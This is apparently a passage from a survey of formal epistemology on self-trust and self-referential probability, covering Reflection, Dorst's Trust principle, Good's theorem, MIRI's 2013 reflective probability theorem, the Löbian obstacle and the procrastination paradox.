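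Roush (2016), in *Knowledge of Our Own Beliefs*, defends people who are ignorant in this way. Roush takes a degree of belief to be a disposition to act, so a recruiter who sincerely denies any racial bias can be wrong about what she believes if she favours some résumés because of the applicants' names. Roush argues that this error need not expose her to a sure loss, provided her credences follow a more general version of the rule C(A | C(A) = r) = r. That rule is Reflection applied to one's credences at a single time.

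### Doubting one's present judgment

People also doubt the credences they have now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* discusses a doctor who has just diagnosed an embolism when a colleague points out that she has not slept for 36 hours. Suppose she is 90% confident, and then learns that when she is this tired and this confident, the objective probability that she is right is only 70%. Under a rule of Roush's that the entry presents, she should lower her credence to 70%. The rule is based on the idea that credences should match known objective probabilities, so someone who learns that she is usually too cautious can also use it to raise her confidence.

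Dawid's miscalibrated forecaster could not coherently correct himself like this, because his forecasts already took his whole record into account. The doctor can, because she settled on 90% before considering how tired she was. But her correction is only as good as her estimate of her own reliability, and she has to use her prior to draw that estimate from studies or case records.

Often nobody has such a figure. In *Evidence: A Guide for the Uncertain*, Dorst calls a person *modest* if she is unsure which credences her evidence supports, and so unsure whether her own are rational. He argues that modesty is sometimes required. Suppose two people look at the same pair of spoons, and one is 70% confident that the top spoon is longer, while the other is less confident. The first should take her companion's lower figure seriously, but if she were certain that the evidence supported exactly 70%,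 she could dismiss it as a mistake. So she should leave open that the evidence supports a different figure.

Let R stand for the credences that the evidence supports, whatever they are. The strict deference principle is R(A | R(A) = t) = t, and Dorst shows that modest people cannot always obey it. In his small example, you and Imani have the same evidence, and exactly one of you has responded to it correctly. Imani is certain that she has, while you think the two of you are equally likely to have done so.

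| | You are right | Imani is right |
|---|---|---|
| R("Imani is right") | 0.5 | 1 |

Suppose you learn that the rational credence in "Imani is right" is 0.5. Imani's credence is 1, so the rational one must be yours, and Imani is not right. Your credence that she is right should therefore fall to 0, but the strict principle tells you to keep it at 0.5. The coin case has the same structure, with "heads" in place of "Imani is right". Dorst shows that anyone who satisfies the strict principle in every case must be certain that the rational credences leave no doubt about which credences are rational.

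### A weaker principle

Adam Elga suggested a repair in 2013, that a person should defer to what the rational credences would be once updated on the fact that they are the rational ones. This handles the Imani example, because if you learned that your credences were the rational ones, you would drop your credence in "Imani is right" to 0.

Elga's principle permits too much, however. Suppose Sybil and Phan know that exactly one of them has the rational credences, and each is 90% confident that the other does. If they learned which of them did, they would agree about everything, so they satisfy Elga's principle. But if Sybil is the rational one, the rational credence that Phan is the rational one is 0.9, and if Phan is, it is 0.1. They can work out in advance that the rational credence favours the wrong answer, and that anyone who bets at even odds on the answer it favours will lose.

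Dorst's alternative, which he calls *Trust*, replaces the equation with an inequality:

R(A | R(A) ≥ t) ≥ t.

If one learns that the evidence supports a credence of at least t in A, one should have a credence of at least t in A. Dorst also requires this to hold after one learns any further information q, with R conditioned on q throughout. Learning the exact rational credence can count against A, because it may be lower than one had expected, but learning only that it is *at least* t cannot, provided that rational credences tend to be higher in truths than in falsehoods.

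Your credences about Imani satisfy Trust. For any t up to 0.5, you already know that the rational credence in "Imani is right" is at least t, so learning this leaves you at 0.5. For any higher t, only Imani's credence is high enough, so you become certain that she is right. Trust also holds for "you are right", where the rational credence is either 0.5 or 0, because learning that it is positive would make you certain that you are right. Your credences about Sybil and Phan do not satisfy Trust, because the rational credence in "it is Phan" is at least 0.9 only if it is Sybil.

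Trust also limits how far a person's opinions can differ from her opinions about what is rational. If she is 90% confident that her evidence supports at least 90% confidence in A, her credence in A must be at least 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. A similar inequality holds for logical inductors, which are computable reasoners about mathematics. Trust also implies that if a person should be certain of something, she should be certain that she should be. Dorst accepts this implication, but many philosophers deny it.

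### Why look before deciding?

Dorst's main argument for Trust builds on a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. Good showed that someone who maximises expected utility should never expect to do worse by looking at free evidence before she decides. Suppose the forecaster is considering a picnic that would gain her $50 if it stays dry and cost her $50 if it rains, while staying at home is worth nothing. With a credence of 0.40 in rain, she expects to gain $10 by going. If she reads the barometer first, she will stay at home if it is falling. If it is steady (probability 0.60), she will go and expect to gain about $33. Reading the barometer therefore raises her overall expectation from $10 to $20.

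The proof is that waiting lets her choose the best act for each reading, whereas deciding now means choosing one act for all of them. If she waits, she could still choose the same act every time, so her expected gain is at least as large. The theorem assumes that looking does not itself lower her utility, and that she will condition on what she sees and then choose the best act by her new credences.

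Good's assumptions rule out modesty, so Dorst asks what remains without them. He proves that a person satisfies Trust if she should always expect the option her evidence supports, whatever it is, to be at least as good as any particular option she could name now, and if the same goes for better-informed evidence. He also proves the converse for models in which all doubt about the rational credences comes from doubt about what one should be certain of, and conjectures that it holds generally.

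The case of the woman with the coin shows how this differs from strict deference. Tomorrow she will either know that it landed heads or have the same credences as today, so she loses nothing by waiting until then to decide. Zollman and Dorst point out that she could satisfy Reflection by ignoring the news of heads and staying at 0.5 either way, but that would make her decisions worse.

### What a bad prior can satisfy

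These principles describe a reasoner who trusts herself, and breaking them can be a useful warning. For example, the woman who expects to take LSQ has a reason to settle her affairs tonight. But satisfying the principles does not show that a reasoner deserves her own trust, because the proofs assume only that her credences are coherent and that she expects to handle evidence properly.

Someone who uses the reversed rule for coins meets every condition. Before the first toss, her credence that the second will land heads is 1/2. After a head it will be 1/3 and after a tail 2/3, which average to 1/2, as Reflection requires. By her own credences, she should also value free evidence. If she must bet $1 at even odds on the second toss, she expects to break even without seeing the first, but to gain about 33 cents if she can watch it and bet on the opposite result. But if the coin's bias was picked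 uniformly at random, as Laplace's rule assumes, the two tosses match two thirds of the time, so she loses an average of 33 cents by watching the first toss.

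## A probability function that can describe itself (2013)

Van Fraassen's principle treats a person's future credence as a fact about the world, like a barometer reading. This causes no problems for questions such as whether it will rain. But a reasoner that can think about mathematics can also form statements about its own credences, and some of these make the principle impossible to satisfy.

### Believing oneself calibrated

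Paul Christiano raised the problem for mathematical reasoning in his essay *Trusting Yourself (Formally)*. He imagines a reasoner with a deduction engine that proves mathematical statements. Running the engine uses energy that the reasoner could save by guessing at random, so the reasoner wants to know that the engine is worth running. Suppose the reasoner must open either box A or box B. In Christiano's view, saying that the engine is useful here means that if the engine proves that A is better, then A is better. By Löb's theorem, the engine can prove this conditional only if it also proves that A is better.

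A commenter objected that the reasoner need not prove this. It could work out that random guesses would usually turn out badly, and keep the engine for that reason. Christiano was not persuaded, because expecting the engine to do better than guessing seems to require the statement that Löb's theorem blocks. He suspected that the solution was to weaken that statement with some "probably"s.

His essay defines a kind of *self-calibration*. For a statement A, a probability p and a time T, let

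- S₁ be "at time T, my credence in A is p", and
- S₂ be "at time T, my credence in A is p, and A is true".

The reasoner believes itself calibrated about A if, for every p, its credence in S₂ is p times its credence in S₁. The forecaster with the barometer meets this condition. She gives probability 0.40 to ending up with a credence of 0.75 in rain, and probability 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.30 to ending up with that credence and it raining. When the credence in S₁ is positive, dividing both sides by it gives van Fraassen's principle.

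For p = 1, the condition makes the reasoner certain that if it is certain of A, then A is true. This is the soundness schema with "certain" in place of "provable", and Christiano thought that Löb's argument would then make the reasoner certain of every A. He asked whether it would help to add a margin of error, so that the credence in S₂ only has to lie between (p − 0.01) and (p + 0.01) times the credence in S₁. A commenter complained that this margin is wide for rare events, since it lets a reasoner give a hopeless lottery ticket a chance of nearly 1%.

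### A sentence about its own probability

Let G be the sentence "my credence in G is below one half". The diagonal lemma, which also produces the sentence used in Löb's proof, guarantees that such a G exists for any reasoner that can describe its own credences in a language containing arithmetic.

Suppose a coherent reasoner knows exactly what its credences are. If its credence in G is below one half, it knows that G is true, so its credence in G should be 1. If its credence is one half or more, it knows that G is false, so its credence should be 0. Both cases are contradictory, so no coherent reasoner can know its own credences exactly.

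Self-calibration doesn't require exact self-knowledge, but it fails for G too. Let G now concern the reasoner's credence at time T, and take any value p below one half. If the credence in G is p, then G is true, so S₁ and S₂ are equivalent. The condition then requires the credence in S₁ to equal p times itself, so that credence must be 0. If p is one half or more, S₂ is impossible, so p times the credence in S₁ is 0, and that credence must again be 0. A reasoner whose credences always have, say, six decimal places would therefore have to be certain that its credence in G will be none of the million or so available values.

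The 1% margin does not help, because a positive number cannot equal 0.51 times itself, and 0.49 times a positive number is never 0. Christiano's margin allows the reasoner to be slightly wrong about how often it is right, whereas the idea that eventually worked lets it be slightly unsure which credence it has.

### The 2013 theorem

Christiano took this idea to a week-long workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) with Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. According to Yudkowsky's announcement, *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, they spent the week proving that one version after another could not work. A day after the workshop was due to end, they found one that worked. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* presented the result as a loophole in Tarski's theorem that a language cannot contain its own truth predicate. An older response to Tarski counts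 sentences like the Liar as neither true nor false. The four researchers found that unsatisfactory because such a language cannot express that a sentence is undefined, and nothing limits how many sentences are undefined.

Their draft, *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, starts from a consistent theory T, such as Peano arithmetic, and adds a new symbol, written here as Pr, to its language. A function P assigns a probability to every sentence of the enlarged language, including those that contain Pr. Pr is meant to describe P.

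The first requirement is that P be coherent. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, states this as three axioms:

- A tautology has probability 1.
- Logically equivalent sentences have the same probability.
- P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ), for all sentences φ and ψ.

P must also give probability 1 to every theorem of T. The functions that meet all these conditions are the ones that come from a probability distribution over *models* of T, a result Yuan attributes to Gaifman. A model is an interpretation of the symbols that makes T's axioms true, and models play the same role here as the four cells in the forecaster's table. P(φ) is the total probability of the models in which φ is true.

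We can recover a distribution over models from P by going through the sentences one by one and building a list at random. We add each sentence with the probability P assigns it given that the list so far is true, and otherwise we add its negation. The finished list settles every sentence in the language, so it describes a model, and the probability that it contains φ is P(φ).

A coherent P can give "PA is consistent" a probability of 0.9, because PA has models in which the sentence is true and others in which it is false. But P must give any claim about the value of a remote digit of π a probability of 0 or 1, because a long enough calculation would prove or refute the claim.

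The second requirement is the outer reflection schema. For every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b,

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < Pr(φ) < b) = 1.

If P gives rain a probability of 0.40, for example, it must give probability 1 to "Pr(rain) is between 0.39 and 0.41", and likewise for any narrower interval around 0.40, but it does not have to give probability 1 to "Pr(rain) is exactly 0.40".

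P cannot satisfy the schema trivially by giving probability 1 to every statement of this form, because a coherent P cannot give probability 1 both to "Pr(φ) is below 0.4" and to "Pr(φ) is above 0.6". The schema also implies a converse. If P gives any positive probability to "a ≤ Pr(φ) ≤ b", then P(φ) lies between a and b, inclusive. If P(φ) were below a, the schema would require P to give probability 1 to "Pr(φ) < a", and therefore probability 0 to "a ≤ Pr(φ) ≤ b". The same argument rules out P(φ) being above b.

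### Liars and truth-tellers

In this language, G is equivalent to "Pr(G) < 1/2".

- If P(G) were below 1/2, the schema would give probability 1 to "Pr(G) < 1/2", and so to G.
- If P(G) were above 1/2, it would give probability 1 to "Pr(G) > 1/2", and so probability 0 to G.
- If P(G) is exactly 1/2, the schema requires only that P give probability 1 to Pr(G)'s being within any given distance of 1/2. That does not determine which side of 1/2 it is on.

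So P(G) = 1/2. Yudkowsky's example uses a threshold of 30%. A reasoner with such a function would assign about a 30% chance to its credence being slightly under 0.3 and a 70% chance to its credence being slightly over. It would still be certain that its credence was between 0.2999 and 0.30001.

No ordinary number is below 1/2 but above 0.49, 0.499, 0.4999 and so on. In the models where G is true, Pr(G) is less than 1/2 by an infinitesimal, a positive quantity smaller than every ordinary positive fraction. These models are unintended, like the ones with infinite pseudo-numbers that Artemov complained about.

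*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) explains why no formula of arithmetic can completely define a probability function that excludes unintended models. In Gaifman and Snir's framework, arithmetical sentences always refer to the ordinary whole numbers, so the true ones have probability 1 and the false ones probability 0. A formula that defined all these probabilities would also define arithmetical truth, contradicting Tarski's theorem. Gaifman and Snir avoid the contradiction by requiring definability only for the function's values on empirical sentences. The 2013 draft avoids it by adding Pr as a new symbol and letting its meaning vary a little from model to model.

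A reader of the announcement pointed out a drawback of this. Let λ be equivalent to "Pr(λ) < 1". If P(λ) were below 1, the schema would give λ probability 1, so P(λ) must be 1. P therefore gives probability 1 to "Pr(λ) < 1", although the actual value of P(λ) is 1. Christiano replied that the function can be wrong about itself by an infinitesimal and that nobody should rely on the probabilities it gives to exact statements. One of the draft's authors considered this a modest limitation and said he never relied on exact comparisons between decimals in programming either.

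*Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* (2014) discusses the opposite sort of sentence, a truth-teller H equivalent to "Pr(H) > 1/2". The schema implies that P(H) is 1 if it is above 1/2, and 0 if it is below 1/2.

| Sentence | Equivalent to | Values of P that the schema allows |
|---|---|---|
| G | Pr(G) < 1/2 | 1/2 |
| λ | Pr(λ) < 1 | 1 |
| H | Pr(H) > 1/2 | 0, 1/2 or 1 |

Ordinary logic settles the corresponding sentence, since by Löb's theorem any sentence equivalent to its own provability is provable. But the schema leaves H open, so two functions could agree on T while one gives H probability 1 and the other gives it probability 0.

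Self-reference also prevents P from giving positive probability to any complete description of the world. Suppose φ has probability 0.2, and let K be equivalent to "φ is true and Pr(K) < 0.1". If P(K) were below 0.1, K would have the same probability as φ, 0.2. If P(K) were above 0.1, K would have probability 0. Both cases are contradictory, so P(K) is 0.1, and K splits φ into two equally probable halves. The same construction can split each half again, indefinitely. A complete description that includes φ settles every such sentence, so it falls within one half at every split and its probability must be 0.

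### Why such a function exists

A graph of G's possible probabilities shows why the approximate schema can succeed where exact self-knowledge fails. The horizontal axis is the credence x that a reasoner thinks it has in G, and the vertical axis is the credence in G that would then be reasonable. Under the schema, the reasonable credence is 1 when x is below 1/2 and 0 when x is above 1/2. At exactly 1/2 it can be anything from 0 to 1, so the graph has a vertical segment there and crosses the diagonal, where the two credences are equal. With exact self-knowledge, a reasoner whose credence was exactly 1/2 would know that G is false, so the segment would disappear and the graph would jump from 1 to 0 without meeting the diagonal.

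One reader recalled wiring the output of a NOT gate back into its input to see whether it would flip between 0 and 1. The output settled at a voltage in between.

The draft's proof applies the same idea to all sentences at once:

1. Take all coherent functions that give T probability 1. Each is a point in a space with one coordinate per sentence, and each coordinate lies between 0 and 1. The set is convex, since the average of two such functions is another, and it is also compact.
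2. For each function Q in the set, list every true statement of the form "a < Q(φ) < b", and write Pr in place of Q. Let f(Q) be the set of coherent functions that give probability 1 to T and to everything on the list. T does not mention Pr, so some model of T satisfies the whole list, and f(Q) is not empty. It is also convex.
3. Suppose functions Q₁, Q₂, … approach Q, while R₁, R₂, … approach R, and each Rₙ belongs to f(Qₙ). If a < Q(φ) < b, then a < Qₙ(φ) < b for every sufficiently late n, so each late Rₙ gives probability 1 to "a < Pr(φ) < b". So does R, which means that R belongs to f(Q).
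4. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem states that under these conditions some P belongs to f(P). That P gives probability 1 to every statement on its own list.

The third step needs strict inequalities. A sequence can approach 1/2 from below without reaching it, so "at least 1/2" can be true of the limit but not of any term in the sequence.

The theorem shows that P exists but gives no method for calculating it. No program could calculate P, because no program can compute a probability function that is coherent with PA, even without the schema. Suppose a program computed such a function, and let D be the sentence "the program gives D at most 1/2". If the program gives D more than 1/2, PA can prove that it does, which refutes D, so the answer should have been 0. If the program gives D 1/2 or less, PA can prove that too, which proves D, so the answer should have been 1.

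### Löb's argument with margins of error

The existence of P does not by itself explain why Löb's argument fails for probabilities, as Armstrong noticed it does. The way to find out is to repeat the argument with credences and look for the step that breaks. The three derivability conditions have natural counterparts, in which δ and ε can be any positive numbers, however small:

- *Condition 1.* If the reasoner is certain of A, it is certain that Pr(A) > 1 − ε.
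- *Condition 2.* It is certain that if Pr(A) ≥ x, then Pr("Pr(A) ≥ x − δ") > 1 − ε.
- *Condition 3.* It is certain that if Pr(A → B) ≥ 1 − s and Pr(A) ≥ 1 − t, then Pr(B) ≥ 1 − s − t.

The outer schema guarantees the first two. The third, the rule that uncertainties at most add up, holds if the reasoner is certain that its credences are coherent. According to *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence and an inner reflection principle*, a function can satisfy the schema and have this certainty, but having both limits what else it can believe about itself.

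Now suppose the reasoner trusts itself about some sentence Q, in the sense that it is certain of "if Pr(Q) ≥ 0.90, then Q". If Löb's theorem carried over, the reasoner would have to be certain of Q. As in the classical proof, take a sentence L equivalent to "if Pr(L) ≥ 0.95, then Q". The reasoner can argue as follows:

1. Suppose Pr(L) ≥ 0.96.
2. By condition 1, my credence in "L implies that if Pr(L) ≥ 0.95, then Q" is at least 0.99. By condition 3, my credence in "if Pr(L) ≥ 0.95, then Q" is at least 0.95.
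3. By condition 2, with δ = 0.01, my credence in "Pr(L) ≥ 0.95" is at least 0.99.
4. By condition 3 again, Pr(Q) ≥ 0.94.
5. This is above 0.90, so Q is true.

The reasoner is now certain that if Pr(L) ≥ 0.96, then Q. To conclude that L is true, it would need the same result for 0.95. A smaller δ lowers the threshold to 0.951 or 0.9501, but the argument never covers a credence in L of exactly 0.95. If δ could be 0, the reasoner would become certain of L, then by condition 1 certain that Pr(L) ≥ 0.95, and so certain of Q.

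*Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* traces the same failure to the difference between "greater than" and "at least". The schema applies to strict inequalities, while its converse applies to non-strict ones, and Löb's argument needs both at the same threshold. Lowering each threshold slightly gets from one to the other, but even that small loss makes the argument fail.

The loss is unavoidable. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) proves that a minimal theory of self-applicable probability becomes inconsistent if one adds the exact principle "if A has probability 1, then it has probability 1 that A has probability 1". The proof uses λ again, now read as "I am not certain of λ". If a reasoner with this principle were certain of λ, it would be certain that it was certain of λ, and therefore certain that λ is false. A coherent reasoner cannot be certain of both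 λ and its negation, so it is not certain of λ. But that is what λ states, so the theory has proved λ, and the reasoner must be certain of it after all.

A simple counterexample shows that the theorem itself fails, not just this proof of it. Let F be "0 = 1". The reasoner is certain that F is false, so by condition 1 it is certain that Pr(not F) is at least 0.99. It also knows that its credences in a sentence and its negation add up to 1, so it is certain that Pr(F) is at most 0.01, and therefore that "Pr(F) ≥ 0.90" is false. A conditional with a false first half is true, so the reasoner is certain of "if Pr(F) ≥ 0.90, then F", even though it is certain that F is false.

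PA cannot take the corresponding step. It proves that 0 = 1 is false, but it cannot conclude that 0 = 1 has no proof, because that would prove PA's consistency. If the credences in a sentence and its negation add up to 1, they cannot both be high. So a reasoner that is certain of its own coherence has in effect assumed a form of consistency from the start.

### Accurate about itself, possibly wrong about everything else

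The counterexample also shows that although Löb's theorem no longer prevents the reasoner from trusting itself, the reasoner has gained no reason to do so. It is certain of "if Pr(F) ≥ 0.90, then F" only because it knows that it does not believe F. For a sentence Q that it does believe, with P(Q) = 0.95, it is certain that Pr(Q) ≥ 0.90, so it is only 95% confident that if Pr(Q) ≥ 0.90, then Q. That is the right attitude, but it merely restates the reasoner's credence in Q.

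The outer schema makes P accurate, up to infinitesimals, about P but not about anything else. The existence theorem assumes only that T is consistent, so T could be PA with the false axiom "PA is inconsistent". P would then give that falsehood probability 1 and still describe its own credences as accurately as any other function the theorem provides. The proof also works if one first fixes the probabilities of all sentences about coin tosses, because the coherent functions with those probabilities still form a compact, convex set. Someone who uses the reversed rule for coins could therefore satisfy the schema.

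Yudkowsky called the result a possible "fundamental triumph" over Tarski's theorem, but he did not think it had removed the Löbian obstacle for self-modifying agents. Doing so would require developing a computable version of the theory and showing that such an agent could use it.

In the discussion, one reader described how an agent might go wrong even with a function that meets every requirement. Act A pays $10 unless a certain liar-like sentence is true, and act B pays $5. The sentence has probability 0.1, so A is worth $9 on average. But this agent estimates an act's value by supposing that it performs the act. If it is already certain that it will choose B, Pr gives choosing A at most an infinitesimal probability. The schema does not constrain probabilities conditional on something to which P gives probability 0, so the function may make the sentence more than 50% likely given A. A then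 looks worth less than $5, and the agent chooses B, as it was certain it would. Another participant had run into similar problems and concluded that the schema was too weak to guide such an agent. He added that requiring the schema to hold on the supposition of A as well would not help, because on that supposition A would have to be the best choice, and it isn't.

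## What a self-describing probability function cannot say, 2013 to 2025

A forecaster whose credences match the frequencies may still doubt that they do. Similarly, the function P that Christiano and his colleagues found in 2013 satisfies the outer reflection schema, but that leaves open how probable P makes the claim that it does. This claim, the inner schema, is a single sentence in P's own language:

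for every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b, if a < Pr(φ) < b, then Pr(a < Pr(φ) < b) = 1.

A reasoner that conforms to the schema is accurate about its own credences, but it must also believe the sentence to use that accuracy as a premise, for instance when deciding whether to rely on its later conclusions.

### Certain of breaking a rule it keeps

Let Z be the sentence "Pr is coherent, gives probability 1 to every theorem of T, and satisfies the inner schema". The impossibility result from the Alignment Forum, mentioned in the last section, is that a coherent function satisfying the outer schema must give Z probability 0. The sentence λ, which is equivalent to "Pr(λ) < 1", provides a short proof:

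1. Suppose Z is true and Pr(λ) is below 1. Then Pr(λ) lies between −1 and 1.
2. By the inner schema, Pr gives probability 1 to "−1 < Pr(λ) < 1".
3. Since Pr is coherent, it also gives probability 1 to the weaker statement "Pr(λ) < 1". That statement is equivalent to λ, so Pr(λ) = 1, which contradicts step 1.
4. So if Z is true, Pr(λ) is not below 1, and λ is false.
5. The outer schema requires P(λ) = 1. P therefore gives probability 0 to λ's being false, and so to Z.

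A function P can satisfy the outer schema and give probability 1 to its own coherence, but it must then also give probability 1 to the false claim that it violates the schema. This mistake comes from P's infinitesimal error about λ. P(λ) is actually 1, so the schema requires nothing in this case, but P gives probability 1 to P(λ) being slightly below 1. If that were true, the schema would require P(λ) to be 1, so P would violate it.

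The argument does not depend on the extreme value 1. Suppose P(Z) is 0.2, and let K be equivalent to "Z is true and Pr(K) < 0.1". As the last section showed for sentences of this form, P(K) must be 0.1. Wherever K is true, the inner schema makes Pr give probability 1 to "Pr(K) < 0.1", so Pr gives K and Z the same probability, which is below 0.1. But by the outer schema, P gives probability 1 to Pr(Z) being close to 0.2, so P(K) must also be 0, which is a contradiction.

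Earlier work had shown only that a reasoner cannot be certain of Z, its own reflection principle. The stronger result, that P(Z) is 0, ruled out a plan for gaining self-trust. Someone who accepts PA can add its soundness schema as new axioms, then do the same for the larger theory, and so on. A probabilistic reasoner would similarly start with some positive credence in Z, condition on it, and repeat the process to gain more and more power to reason about itself. But a reasoner that gives Z probability 0 can neither condition on Z nor come to believe it through other evidence.

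A probability function can be certain of Z if we give up the outer schema. Such a function assigns probability 1 to the claim that it describes itself accurately, but the claim is false.

Readers of the result asked whether a margin of error might rescue the inner schema, as margins had rescued the outer one. Take the weaker rule "if a < Pr(φ) < b, then Pr(a − ε < Pr(φ) < b + ε) > 1 − ε". The outer schema already gives each instance probability 1. If P gives "a < Pr(φ) < b" positive probability, then P(φ) is between a and b, inclusive, and applying the outer schema twice gives the result. A self-trusting reasoner would want the rule for all sentences at once, but that does not follow from the instances, much as PA can prove each instance of its own consistency without proving the general statement. One reply in the discussion sketched a liar-like sentence that would rule out the general rule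 for small enough ε, but its writer wanted someone to check the details.

### The button that every agent leaves to the next

The inner schema shows what a reasoner cannot believe about itself, but even the self-trust it does have can lead it astray, as in the *procrastination paradox*. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes an agent whose only goal is that someone press a certain button, no matter when. It can press the button now, or do nothing and face the same choice at the next step. It reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have found an argument that the button will get pressed anyway. It concludes that someone will press the button either way, so waiting is fine. Every later version reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button.

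The agent's mistake is to trust its successor's argument without limit. If it uses a theory that proves its own soundness schema, it can turn the reasoning above into a formal proof, but by Löb's theorem that theory is inconsistent. An agent that uses ordinary set theory cannot prove that its successor's proofs are reliable, so it fails to justify waiting and presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares describe the Löbian obstacle as the way ordinary set theory solves the paradox, and warn that any method of removing the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

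A finite hierarchy of theories avoids both problems for a while. If the agent starts seven levels above ordinary set theory and drops one level at each step, it can postpone pressing the button at most seven times. An endless chain of theories, each proving the next sound, would be more useful. But Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Procrastination Paradox*, reports a theorem of Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Armstrong that if the theories in such a chain all extend PA, none of them is true of the ordinary whole numbers.

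The button example shows why. Suppose agent n uses theory Tₙ and presses the button unless Tₙ proves Fₙ, the statement that some later agent presses it.

1. Tₙ proves that agent n + 1 will press the button unless Tₙ₊₁ proves Fₙ₊₁.
2. Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is sound. So it proves that if Tₙ₊₁ proves Fₙ₊₁, then some agent after n + 1 presses the button.
3. In both cases some agent after n presses it, so Tₙ proves Fₙ.
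4. This holds for every n, so every agent finds its proof and waits. Each Fₙ is false, although Tₙ proves it.

A finite calculation can confirm that Tₙ proves Fₙ for any particular n. The theories therefore also prove, one agent at a time, that agent 0 does not press the button, agent 1 does not, and so on. They can still be consistent, but only because they have models in which an agent with an infinite pseudo-number presses the button after infinitely many steps.

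The restricted chains from the first section avoid this problem because each theory proves the next one right about a narrower range of statements. Fallenstein and Soares describe an endless chain of sound theories in which each proves the next right about statements of the form "at every time, such-and-such holds", where a calculation can check any particular time. "The agent never destroys the world" can have this form, but "someone eventually presses the button" does not, so no agent in the chain can justify waiting by relying on its successor's proof that someone will press it.

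### Ninety-nine per cent confident, forever

Using credences instead of proofs does not remove the paradox. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) announced Fallenstein's technical report, *Procrastination in probabilistic logic*. Fallenstein and Soares say that the 2013 system is subject to the paradox in almost the same form as proof-based systems. A version of the paradox with a threshold needs only the outer schema. In this version, each agent consults P, and agent n presses the button exactly when Pr(Fₙ) is below 0.99.

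1. Suppose P(Fₙ) were below 0.99. If someone after n + 1 presses the button, then someone after n does, so P(Fₙ₊₁) would be below 0.99 too.
2. By the outer schema, P would give probability 1 to "Pr(Fₙ₊₁) < 0.99", and so to agent n + 1's pressing the button.
3. P(Fₙ) would then be 1, which contradicts the supposition.

So P(Fₙ) is at least 0.99 for every n. Every agent that consults P is almost certain that a later agent will press the button, so it waits, and no agent ever presses it.

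The deductive version needed the assumption that each theory proves the next one sound. In the probabilistic version, P's accuracy about its own values is enough to produce the error. Infinitesimals don't make the error harmless, because an agent that relied on the rounded figure of 99% would go wrong.

P can do this because it may give every particular agent a probability of 0 of pressing the button while giving 99% to someone's pressing it. Countable additivity seems designed to forbid this, since it requires the probability that someone presses the button to equal the limit, as n grows, of the probability that one of the first n agents does. But Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb report in *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* that a theory of self-applicable probability with countable additivity as an axiom is *ω-inconsistent*, meaning that it proves that some number has a certain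 property and also proves of each particular number that it lacks the property. The theories in the endless chain have the same fault. The three philosophers consider it almost as bad as a contradiction, and recommend a weaker theory without the axiom.

*Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* derives the paradox for agents with a device for predicting one another. The paradox requires an infinite sequence of agents, because a last agent would know that nobody comes after it and would press the button. It is therefore unclear how much the paradox should worry anyone who will never face such a sequence. In the discussion under the paper, one reader found it hard to take seriously because so many ways of reasoning fail in infinite decision problems. Another gave what he considered his best reply, that people see at once that the only way to get the button pressed is to press it,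 so a formal account of reasoning that misses this is incomplete.

Giving the agent a goal that discounts delay also helps. Suppose the button is worth 1 if someone presses it now, 1/2 at the next step, 1/4 at the one after, and so on. To justify waiting, an agent would have to show that waiting is worth at least 1, and proving that someone will press the button eventually is not enough. Fallenstein and Soares prove that, with a suitable discount, the comparison between acting and waiting takes the form that their restricted chain can handle. This is a good answer for agents with such goals, but it changes the problem the agent faces and does not correct P's false confidence.

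### When holding a credence changes the facts

Philosophers have instead asked what a rational person should believe about sentences like G, "my credence in G is below one half". Campbell-Moore's thesis *Self-referential probability* (2016) notes that such sentences resemble ordinary cases in which confidence in something can affect whether it happens, as when a nervous jumper falls short because she expected to.

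Michael Caie argued in 2013 that such cases can make it rational to be incoherent. Suppose a woman wants to minimise her total Brier penalty for her credences in G and in its negation.

| Credence in G | Credence in "not G" | Is G true? | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | No | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1 | No | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | Yes | 1.125 |

The first row is the best a coherent person can do. The second row is better, and no other pair of credences beats it, but it is incoherent because its entries add up to 1.5.

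According to the usual accuracy argument for coherence, any incoherent credences have a coherent rival that is more accurate whatever the truth is. The third row is such a rival to the second. Its penalty is only 0.125 if G is false, and 1.125 if G is true, which is still less than the 1.25 the second row would receive. But this comparison holds the truth of G fixed while her credences change. If she moved to 0.25, she would make G true and do much worse.

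Campbell-Moore published a reply to Caie in 2015. One problem with judging credences by the facts they would bring about is that this standard can reward someone for denying the obvious. Suppose a device reads a man's mind and will toss ten fair coins, unless he gives credence 0 to the plain fact that he is holding a cup, in which case it makes all ten land heads. Denying the cup adds 1 to his penalty but removes 2.5 for the coins, because he can now be certain of each one instead of 50% confident. By this standard, he should therefore deny what he can see. He would be choosing a useful state of mind, and it seems wrong to call that a response to evidence. But the same objection makes it hard to say what he or the woman with G *should* believe, since she has no evidence about G apart from the credence she is about to adopt.

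Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, argues that the rational response is to suspend judgment. Campbell-Moore's *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* (2015) offers a formal theory that allows for something similar by leaving some probabilities open. It adapts Saul Kripke's theory of truth, which assigns truth values to sentences in stages, starting with those that do not mention truth. The Liar never gets a value because it depends only on itself. In Campbell-Moore's version, each possible situation gives some sentences a truth value and leaves others without one. The probability of a sentence is at least the total probability of the situations that make it true, and at most 1 minus the total for those that make it false.

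For the forecaster with the barometer, "it will rain" still has probability 0.40. G has only a probability range, from 0 to 1. "It will rain or G is true" is true whenever it rains, so its probability lies between 0.40 and 1.

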